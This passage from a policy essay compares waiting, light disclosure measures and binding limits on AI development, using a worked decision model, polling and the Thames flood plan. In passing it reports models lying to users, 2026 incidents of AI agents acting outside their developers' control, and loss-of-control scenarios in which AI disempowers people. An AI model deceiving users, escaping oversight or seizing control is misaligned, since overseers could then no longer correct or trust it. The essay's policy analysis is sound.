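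Not all free-speech advocates accept the objection. The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the Ninth Circuit to reject xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the law on training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision ten days later. The climate ruling also offers some support for disclosure, since the judges credited studies which found that requiring companies to report their own emissions had reduced those emissions by about 7% to 8%.

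### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most influential argument against drastic AI policy is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who support several early measures. The paper forecasts that AI will transform society over decades, which is the gradual view that one side brought to the joint statement in Asterisk. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. A review in Jotwell predicted that readers would misinterpret the word "normal" and noted that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

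Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend their argument about slow adoption to misuse, since a criminal can use a new capability without reorganising a company. For misuse, they ask whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. For example, software that finds security flaws automatically has outperformed people for years, and anyone can download it. Defenders gained because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems.

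Narayanan and Kapoor's main remedy is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These steps would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and complain that the US government has taken no concrete action on any of these. Their position is closer to the case for early, reversible steps than to Thierer's, although they would spend more on defending society and less on overseeing developers.

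*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its policy conclusions are still similar to Kapoor and Narayanan's, which suggests that the case for resilience does not depend on AI being a normal technology. That case assumes that governments will invest in resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of doing so. If the government neglects resilience, they expect it to resort to harsher and less effective controls later.

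### What evidence would justify rules

Permissionless innovation allows restrictions when there is a compelling case of serious harm, but does not define "compelling" or "serious". Kapoor and Narayanan are more specific. They set a higher bar for measures that restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden people who are not directly responsible, or bypass the normal legislative process. The bar rises further if a less restrictive alternative would work. It is therefore fairly low for a transparency duty passed through ordinary legislation and very high for an emergency order that bans model releases.

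Several findings would count as evidence for acting. Courts might turn away injured people because no existing law covered their case or because they could not obtain proof. Hospitals and power companies might suffer repeated breaches despite having good AI tools for defence. To justify limits on releases, a government would also need evidence that the limits would work, for example because open-weight models had fallen years behind. Evidence that compliance was cheap and did not delay products might be enough to justify disclosure duties.

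Some harms, such as AI security incidents, are no longer speculative. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses 2026 incidents involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the software repository RubyGems and an Australian government health portal. These incidents are weaker evidence about catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, so a supporter of waiting could accept incident reporting because of them and still reject licensing.

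Requiring proof of harm before acting is hardest to defend when the first disaster could kill many people. Supporters of waiting could accept near misses as evidence instead, but governments would then need a reliable way to learn of them, which existing law may not provide.

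## The case for binding limits now

Supporters of binding limits argue mainly that leaving AI developers unrestricted is harder to undo than restricting them. A government can repeal an unnecessary law, but it cannot recall a published AI model or bring back people who died in an attack. Advocates of light measures favor them partly because they are easy to undo, and supporters of limits reply that the decision to leave developers unrestricted should be judged by the same standard.

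One argument for binding limits now is that delaying a rule is harder to reverse than adopting it. For example, a law might require a company to get approval before it publishes a model's weights. If the law turns out to be unnecessary, legislators can repeal it, and the company publishes a year or two late. Without the law, if a published model turns out to help people make biological weapons, nobody can retrieve the copies.

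### Harms that nobody can undo

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gives a detailed version of the argument. It distinguishes disasters that humanity would probably survive, such as wars and engineered pandemics, from loss of control, which humanity might not survive. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and become capable enough to disempower people permanently. A government could still pass the law it had lacked after a pandemic, but there might be no government able to do so after a loss of control.

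Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues, who consider that high enough to justify a halt. They point out that governments already impose strict precautions on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. One weakness of this comparison is that engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, whereas the 10% figure summarises opinions about an unprecedented event. Still, Jones's calculations suggest that even a 1% chance would justify very large spending, though they don't cover a prohibition, which has different drawbacks.

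Mass-casualty attacks are the main worry about published weights. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the light-touch approach "extremely unsafe", partly because they expect it to lead to the open release of highly capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond to misuse by strengthening society's defences, but Barnett and Scher doubt this would be enough, since some weapons, including biological ones, appear much easier to make than to defend against.

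Limits can also cause permanent losses. If a pause delays a treatment by two years, repealing the pause does not help the patients who died in the meantime. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal would give up benefits from AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. A new regulator or inspection system might also be hard to dismantle. The case for limits therefore depends on whether the permanent losses they prevent are larger than the ones they cause. It is clearest for loss of control, which would end people's ability to correct any mistake. There is little reason to restrict a weak model, even though publishing its weights is also permanent.

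### What supporters would limit

The narrowest limits prohibit particular uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans some systems that score people on their social behaviour, but developers may still build the underlying model. A ban on a capability goes further and forbids models that can do a certain thing, such as help design a nuclear weapon, whatever their owners intend.

Licensing covers a whole class of models and lets development continue with permission. Requiring a licence before release lets a regulator examine a finished model, but it comes too late if someone has already stolen the weights or the model does damage during the developer's internal use. Requiring a licence before training avoids both problems, but the regulator then has to judge the model from the developer's plans, before it exists.

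The broadest proposals would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. The best-known is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, launched in late 2025. It calls for a prohibition until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

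Stuart Russell, another AI scientist who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". In a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On his reading, the statement resembles a licence with a very demanding test. But it doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or when the public has consented, so legislators would have to settle both before turning it into law.

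Scher and colleagues offer a more precise design, an international agreement led by the United States and China. It sets two compute thresholds:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody could train a new model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training.

Developers could train freely below 10^22 operations, and people could keep using existing models. To make cheating difficult, the agreement would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods, which can make models more capable without more computation. The halt could last for decades.

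### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that includes all these kinds of limit except bans on particular uses. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a proposed permanent ban on any system that meets either of two definitions. The first covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

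The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. The bill would separately ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

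### If capabilities jump

Gathering information first helps only if a government has time to use it. Scher and colleagues doubt it will have that time, because AI systems may soon carry out AI research themselves. The experts they cite give median dates for this ranging from 2028 to 2033. Each generation of systems could then help build the next, and progress to substantially superhuman AI might take months or a few years.

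Suppose AI systems take over AI research in January and reach superintelligence 12 months later. A developer that reports every quarter would tell the government in April. If legislators began work on a bill immediately and needed two years, the law would arrive 15 months after superintelligence, so even a complete and accurate report could make no difference.

Delay may also make limits harder to enforce. Inspectors can verify a cap on training today because frontier models require thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and supply bottlenecks to loosen. A government that postpones a limit to keep its options open may later be unable to enforce one. This risk seriously weakens the case for waiting, even without a sudden jump in capabilities.

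The jump is uncertain. Even the AI specialists in the pilot study described by Bengio and colleagues thought it unlikely that six years' worth of progress would soon happen in two. A government that had already drafted a law might also be able to act on a warning at the start of such a period. The argument from speed therefore supports preparation as well as immediate limits.

Barnett and Scher recommend a version of this in which governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, and use it when the political will exists. They think even people who doubt that a halt is necessary should want the ability to order one. Legislators have also proposed domestic shutdown powers, but Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is unclear who would use them and when.

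### The cost of a badly drawn limit

The Sanders–Casar bill shows how hard it is to define what to ban. On the day Sanders announced it, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AI at roughly human level. A system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks would meet the bill's first definition. The permanent ban could therefore apply to a product already on sale, although Casar presents the bill as leaving room for medical breakthroughs. The 2025 statement's definition is much narrower, covering only systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks".

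The ban on systems with the capacity to deceive raises a similar difficulty. Scher and colleagues report that current models sometimes lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Read literally, the ban would cover many existing models. If regulators instead applied it only to serious or deliberate deception, they would need a test to distinguish such deception from ordinary error.

Compute thresholds are clearer, but they can also restrict the wrong models. The limit of 10^24 operations is a hundred times lower than the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. It would have blocked the training of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which used roughly four and five times that much compute and which anyone can now download. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high is far worse than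 setting it too low. They would let the parties adjust it later. Their caution is reasonable if the danger is extinction, but it would be a poor reason to prohibit ordinary products over a smaller risk.

### Development moving abroad

A national limit may also fail to prevent the harm. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They therefore reject a unilateral halt and propose an agreement that covers every country.

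The Sanders–Casar bill would begin with a domestic pause and direct the US government to seek international agreements. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without such an agreement. The six-month estimate supports their objection. A short pause could still be worthwhile if the government used it to write rules or negotiate, but the delay alone would achieve little.

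How easily developers could escape a limit depends on its form. A cap on training applies where the computers are, so a company might avoid it by building a data centre in another country. A requirement to get a licence before release can apply to everyone who sells in a market, as it does for medicines, so a company would not escape it by moving its laboratory. But licensing would not stop people from downloading a model published abroad.

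### The chance of adoption

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. The Sanders–Casar bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). President Trump describes AI as a race with China and opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme" to control it. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

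Supporters can reply that the politics changed in 2026. After several incidents that summer in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, as Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the Sanders–Casar bill. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

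Public opinion offers some support for a pause. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune reported in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) that 48% said AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31% preferred to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Among 2024 voters, 58% of those who chose Kamala Harris and 44% of those who chose Donald Trump supported a pause.

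The result depends partly on the choices pollsters offer. The "good enough" option combines a judgment about today's AI with a policy, and people who want slower development have no obvious option to choose. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, gave respondents four options. In that poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These answers favour some form of licensing more clearly than a halt.

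In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agreed it was safe. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence, but the closest figure in the press release is that 5% supported the current unregulated development. People who reject unregulated development could want anything from a disclosure law to a ban.

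Few voters had made AI a priority by early summer. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, ending on June 3, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named it among their top two issues. Most of the summer's incidents came later, so the 6% may be out of date. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that by late September, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, but 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. The events of 2026 have made some binding rule more likely, but they have done much less to make a permanent ban likely in the near future. The support for independent standards suggests that a majority might form around them.

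### Whether to support light measures as well

Supporters of limits have reason to back reporting duties and registries, because a regulator cannot enforce a cap on training without knowing who has the chips and what they are doing with them. Scher and colleagues list mandatory reporting and whistleblowers among the ways to locate chips, and suggest introducing their agreement in stages. Barnett and Scher ask how much transparency governments should have into private AI development. A government that already had reporting duties and registries could impose a limit sooner, and these measures would provide some protection even if a limit never passed.

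A supporter of limits might still refuse to back a transparency law for fear that it would replace a stronger one. Legislators have little time for AI, and a modest law may let them move on to other subjects. Supporters of limits might also object on moral grounds to a law that lets a company build something it considers potentially catastrophic as long as it files the right documents.

Better information could also encourage a government to race. Officials who learned how useful a model was in war might decide to build a stronger one before China did. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and loss of control from such a national project as high. This concern applies mainly to confidential reports on military capabilities, so it is a weak reason to oppose whistleblower protection or a public account of safety incidents.

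## When learning first is worth more than acting or waiting

Supporters of waiting, light measures and binding limits disagree about how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do, what limits would cost, and how likely a government is to discover the danger and act in time. A single decision model can represent all three positions, and each is the best choice for some values of these four quantities.

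### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk. Only their relative sizes matter.

- The danger is real with probability 0.1.
- If it is real and nobody prevents it, it causes harm of 100.
- Binding limits cost 8 and prevent all of the harm.
- A government that waits has a 0.3 chance of learning of a real danger and imposing limits in time.
- Light measures cost 0.2 and raise that chance to 0.6.

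A government that imposes limits now loses 8 whether or not the danger is real. One that waits loses nothing if the danger is absent. If the danger is real, it has a 0.7 chance of suffering the full harm of 100 and a 0.3 chance of imposing limits instead and losing 8, so it loses 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 8 = 72.4 on average. Since the danger is real one time in ten, the expected loss from waiting is 7.24. With light measures, the average loss if the danger is real falls to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 8 = 44.8. A tenth of that is 4.48, and the measures themselves add 0.2, so the expected loss is 4.68.

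| Policy | Loss if the danger is absent | Average loss if it is real | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 72.4 | 7.24 |
| Light measures | 0.2 | 45.0 | 4.68 |
| Limits now | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Light measures have the lowest expected loss, and they would still beat waiting at any cost below 2.76, almost 14 times the assumed 0.2. In this example, critics could be right that disclosure duties cost several times what Winter and Bullock suggest and still have reason to support them.

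### Where each position is best

The next table changes one quantity at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Quantity | Starting value | Waiting is best | Light measures are best | Limits now are best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the danger is real | 10% | Below 0.7% | 0.7% to 17% | Above 17% |
| Harm if nobody prevents it | 100 | Below 15 | 15 to 183 | Above 183 |
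| Cost of binding limits | 8 | Above 93 | 4.5 to 93 | Below 4.5 |

Supporters of limits may agree with supporters of light measures about how likely the danger is, but think the harm would be worse. At a probability of 10%, limits are the better choice once the harm is more than about 23 times the loss from the limits, and most people would put human extinction far above that. Winter and Bullock's reply that restrictions could forfeit enormous benefits is therefore very important to their case, because a larger loss from limits lowers the ratio of harm to loss.

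The chance of timely action differs by policy, so it is harder to put in a table. Limits are better than light measures if light measures lead to timely action less than about 24% of the time, and better than waiting if waiting leads to it less than about 22% of the time. If AI progress were so fast that both chances fell below these levels, a government would do best to impose limits immediately.

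Light measures are much easier to justify when compared with waiting. If the danger has a 10% probability, they need to raise the chance of timely action by only about two percentage points to justify their cost. If the probability is 1%, they need to raise it by about 22 points. Someone who considers the danger remote can therefore reasonably demand much stronger evidence that reporting and testing work.

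Light measures could also make governments complacent, so that a weak rule lowers the chance of a stronger one. This effect is called substitution. Suppose a government that waits always acts on the dangers it discovers, while one with a disclosure law discovers twice as many but sometimes decides that the existing law is enough. The second government would do worse than the first if it acted on less than about 54% of the dangers it discovered.

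### Quasi-option value

Economists worked out the theory behind learning first in the 1970s, for decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner deciding whether to develop a wilderness area. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness, but more information will arrive later. A planner who compares only today's expected benefits will develop too readily, because development removes the chance to use that information. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

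The extra value of not developing yet is called quasi-option value. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, and it exists even for a planner who does not mind risk.

In the example, a government that waited with no prospect of learning would expect to lose 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it would do better to impose limits at a cost of 8. A 0.3 chance of learning in time cuts the expected loss from waiting to 7.24, which makes waiting better than imposing limits. The difference of 2.76 between the two expected losses from waiting is the quasi-option value of not yet committing to limits. Light measures double this value to 5.52, before subtracting their cost.

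*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the value of information is a separate quantity. It is the amount by which information lowers the expected loss of a government that always makes its best choice. Without information, the best choice is to impose limits, with an expected loss of 8. If a government could learn the truth for certain before deciding, it would impose limits only when the danger was real and would lose 0.8 on average, so perfect and timely information is worth 7.2. The information a government gets by simply waiting is worth 0.76, and the information it gets from light measures is worth 3.52. Either figure would be zero if the government would do the same thing whatever it learned.

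Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) turned this reasoning into a rule for business investment. A firm should commit to an irreversible project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. A government can apply a similar test to limits. If it adopts light measures first, it imposes limits in only 6% of cases, which saves 7.52 on average. Deferring the limits also adds 4 in expected harm, and the measures cost 0.2, so the government comes out 3.32 ahead.

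### Irreversibility on both sides

Arrow and Fisher's planner can reverse preservation but not development, so their result favours preservation. AI policy lacks this asymmetry, because both a cap on training and the release of a model's weights can cause permanent losses. The OECD guidance notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible, for example when a firm buys equipment that has only one use.

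"Waiting" can mean different things for a government and for society. A government that delays a rule keeps its own choice open, but developers carry on building in the meantime. For society, this resembles letting bulldozers into a wilderness while the planner studies whether to preserve it, and the closest equivalent of preservation would be a pause in development. Advocates of light measures and advocates of limits can therefore both appeal to quasi-option value, and the theory alone does not settle which of them is right. They have to compare the losses that each choice would make permanent.

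How the information arrives also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whatever the planner decided. Much information about AI must be obtained from developers, so a government that only waits will learn less than the planner in their model. That favours light measures over waiting. Other information comes only from building and using more capable models, which is a reason against a pause.

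The original result best fits all-or-nothing choices, but governments can also choose a small limit. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner can choose any level of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the case for keeping flexibility holds in more cases than economists had generally recognised, including when information is worth more to people who have more freedom to act on it. Even so, the theory does not rule out a modest limit as the best first step.

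### Why "low-regret" does not mean minimax regret

In decision theory, regret is the difference between the loss someone suffers and the smallest loss they could have had if they had known the facts. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that a person who cannot assign probabilities should choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This rule, called minimax regret, appeals to people who think nobody can say how likely an AI catastrophe is.

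In the example, if the danger is absent, waiting is the best policy and loses nothing. Light measures then have a regret of 0.2, and limits have a regret of 8. If the danger is real, imposing limits is the best policy, with a loss of 8. Waiting loses 72.4 on average, for a regret of 64.4, and light measures lose 45.0, for a regret of 37.0.

| Policy | Regret if the danger is absent | Regret if it is real | Largest regret |
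|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Light measures | 0.2 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Limits now | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Limits now are therefore the minimax-regret choice. Light measures would be the choice under this rule only if they led to timely action about 92% of the time, or if limits cost about 29. In policy debates, however, "low-regret" describes a measure that causes little regret if the danger turns out to be absent. Light measures meet that description, with a regret of 0.2, but their regret can be large if the danger is real and the warning comes too late.

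Advocates of light measures therefore still have to argue about probabilities, even if they call their proposals low-regret. Their case rests on expected losses, so it depends on the danger being fairly unlikely. They do have a good reason to reject minimax regret, which ignores how likely each outcome is and would still lead to limits if the danger had a probability of one in a million. Few people would want governments to regulate every technology that way.

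### False alarms, unknown probabilities and repeal

The example has no false alarms, but in practice an ambiguous test result might lead a government to impose limits, at a cost of 8, when the danger was absent. If the probability of danger is 10%, light measures would still beat waiting unless false alarms occurred in more than about 36% of the cases without danger. If the probability is 1%, a false-alarm rate of 1% would eliminate their advantage. A government that thinks the risk is small should therefore worry as much about the quality of the information as about its cost.

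It also treats learning as all or nothing, whereas real evidence usually shifts an estimate a little. If a test result moved a government's estimate from 10% to 15%, the government would still prefer light measures, but at 20% it would prefer limits. Nobody can calculate the starting figure from past cases, but a government has to decide only whether the probability lies between 0.7% and 17%. People who disagree about that have little data to settle it.

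Repeal could change the ranking. The figure of 8 assumes that a government bears the full cost of limits even if the danger is absent. If the cost instead builds up evenly over the life of the law, and legislators repeal an unnecessary law halfway through, the expected loss from limits now would fall to 4.4, slightly below the 4.68 for light measures. Supporters of limits therefore gain a lot from making them easy to repeal, but they need good information to know when repeal is safe. This information would be hard to get, because a government can discover a danger from one incident but may never be certain that there is none.

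If limits are permanent, a mistake causes a loss of more than 8. A permanent reporting duty could likewise cause a loss of more than 0.2, because agencies might add requirements or keep the duty in place for decades after people stop reading the reports.

### Whether the time for learning is shrinking

A government's chance of acting in time depends on how long it has between the first warning and the harm. In November 2026 OpenAI released data suggesting that one part of AI development had sped up sharply.

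The data concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, averaged over all the pieces. Lower scores mean better prediction. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct next piece, and 0.76 to about 47%.

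OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to give developers a shared basis for safety standards. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI that the models had not seen in training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

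Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that people should expect further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By a rough calculation, OpenAI would have needed about three years to reduce the loss that far at the earlier rate, but would need five or six months at the 2026 rate. A bill may take two years, so these capabilities could arrive before a legislature passes one.

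There are several reasons not to read this as a sevenfold cut in the time available. One is that loss is an incomplete measure of what models can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved enormously over that period, mainly because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rises 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier. Loss could therefore have understated progress before 2026 and exaggerated the change since.

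The broad capability indices have no matching break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to reason, so gains in one ability may have offset slower gains in the other.

The jump may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace should slow again when the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges testing the models on a small amount of text.

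Other evidence suggests a smaller acceleration. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, and Techkoll reports that it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark progress had sped up 1.9-fold since that month. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures had sped up, with progress two to three times as fast once reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools. These benchmark and capability measures are closer than loss to what a government needs to know, and they suggest that progress has sped up by a factor of two or three.

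Nobody knows how a faster pace would affect the chance of timely action. The table shows what would happen in the example if both chances fell to a half or a third of their starting values.

| Chance of timely action (waiting, light measures) | Wait | Light measures | Limits now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 7.24 | 4.68 | 8 |
| 0.15 and 0.3 | 8.62 | 7.44 | 8 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 9.08 | 8.36 | 8 |

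If the chances halve, waiting becomes the worst policy and light measures remain the best by a narrow margin. If they fall to a third, limits become the best policy. Faster progress therefore first weakens the case for waiting, but a factor of two or three is enough to put the case for light measures in doubt too.

Learning itself may also be getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), finds that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. But governments can give themselves more time by getting information sooner. METR dates the break in OpenAI's loss to February 2026, and the public learned of it on November 22, when the company chose to publish. If companies had been required to report pretraining loss every quarter, officials could have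 seen the first unusual result by the summer, although one or two data points would not have shown whether it was the start of a trend.

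## Whether triggers can tell governments when to tighten the rules

Information helps a government only if it leads to a decision in time, and triggers are one way to speed up that decision. Legislators agree in advance on a measurable condition and on what will follow once AI systems meet it. For example, they might require developers to get an outside audit before each release once a model can break into a well-defended network unaided. Most of the debate then happens before anyone has a finished product to defend.

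Flood planners have long experience with triggers, because they must plan walls and barriers decades before they know how far the sea will rise.

### Adaptive policy pathways

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set out a method for planning under this kind of uncertainty. Planners choose a first action and work out what could follow it, instead of fixing one plan for the whole century. The main steps are:

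1. **Set objectives.** Planners state what they want to achieve, such as a maximum yearly chance of flooding, and list what they do not know.
2. **Find the point at which each action stops working.** A wall of a given height protects a town up to a certain sea level. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this the adaptation tipping point.
3. **Map the alternative routes.** The result often looks like a metro map. Each line is an action, and the stations are places where planners can change to another one.
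4. **Choose the first actions** and protect the later options that might be needed.
5. **Choose signposts and triggers.** A signpost is a quantity to watch, and a trigger is the value at which the next action begins. The trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the time the next action takes to prepare.
6. **Monitor the signposts** and revise the plan.

The second step separates the sea level at which a defence fails from the date when the sea reaches that level. People who disagree about the date can still agree on what to do at that level, and triggers for AI are attractive for the same reason.

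### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, is a well-known example. It benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The plan's largest decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a set of gates that close against high tides. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four options for the end of the century: improving the barrier, improving it and adding flood storage, building a new one, or building one with locks that let boats pass during more frequent closures.

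Smaller decisions have numerical thresholds. Engineers will raise the defences downstream of the barrier when the chance of the water level at Southend-on-Sea exceeding 5.24 metres in any year rises above 0.1%. The first stage adds 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place.

The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators for the Thames Estuary, starting with sea level. Its five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), explains that sea-level data help the agency judge when to raise defences and when to build major works such as a new barrier. By the ten-year review, the agency had found that sea-level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that defences were deteriorating faster.

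The updated plan kept the same route but brought two deadlines forward. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for choosing an end-of-century option from 2050 to 2040. All the options stay open until that choice is made. The agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* requires the chosen option to be in place by 2070, which leaves 30 years between decision and completion. The agency also intends to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, which will make it last longer.

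The Thames plan is good evidence that monitoring can change a government's timetable, but weaker evidence that a government will pay for an expensive response when one is needed, because the decision on the barrier is still years away.

### The same steps for AI

Several organisations have carried out parts of the method for AI.

| Step | Equivalent in AI policy | Closest attempt so far |
|---|---|---|
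| Objective | A maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe | Company safety frameworks describe outcomes to avoid, mostly without a probability |
| Tipping point | The capability at which present safeguards no longer give enough protection | Capability thresholds in the same frameworks |
| Routes | An order of measures, such as disclosure, then audits, then licences | Winter and Bullock would add audits after reporting rules; Scher and colleagues would introduce their agreement in stages |
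| Signposts | Regular measurements of capability | METR's measurements of task length; the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests |
| Triggers | A result that sets off a planned measure | Companies' if-then commitments |

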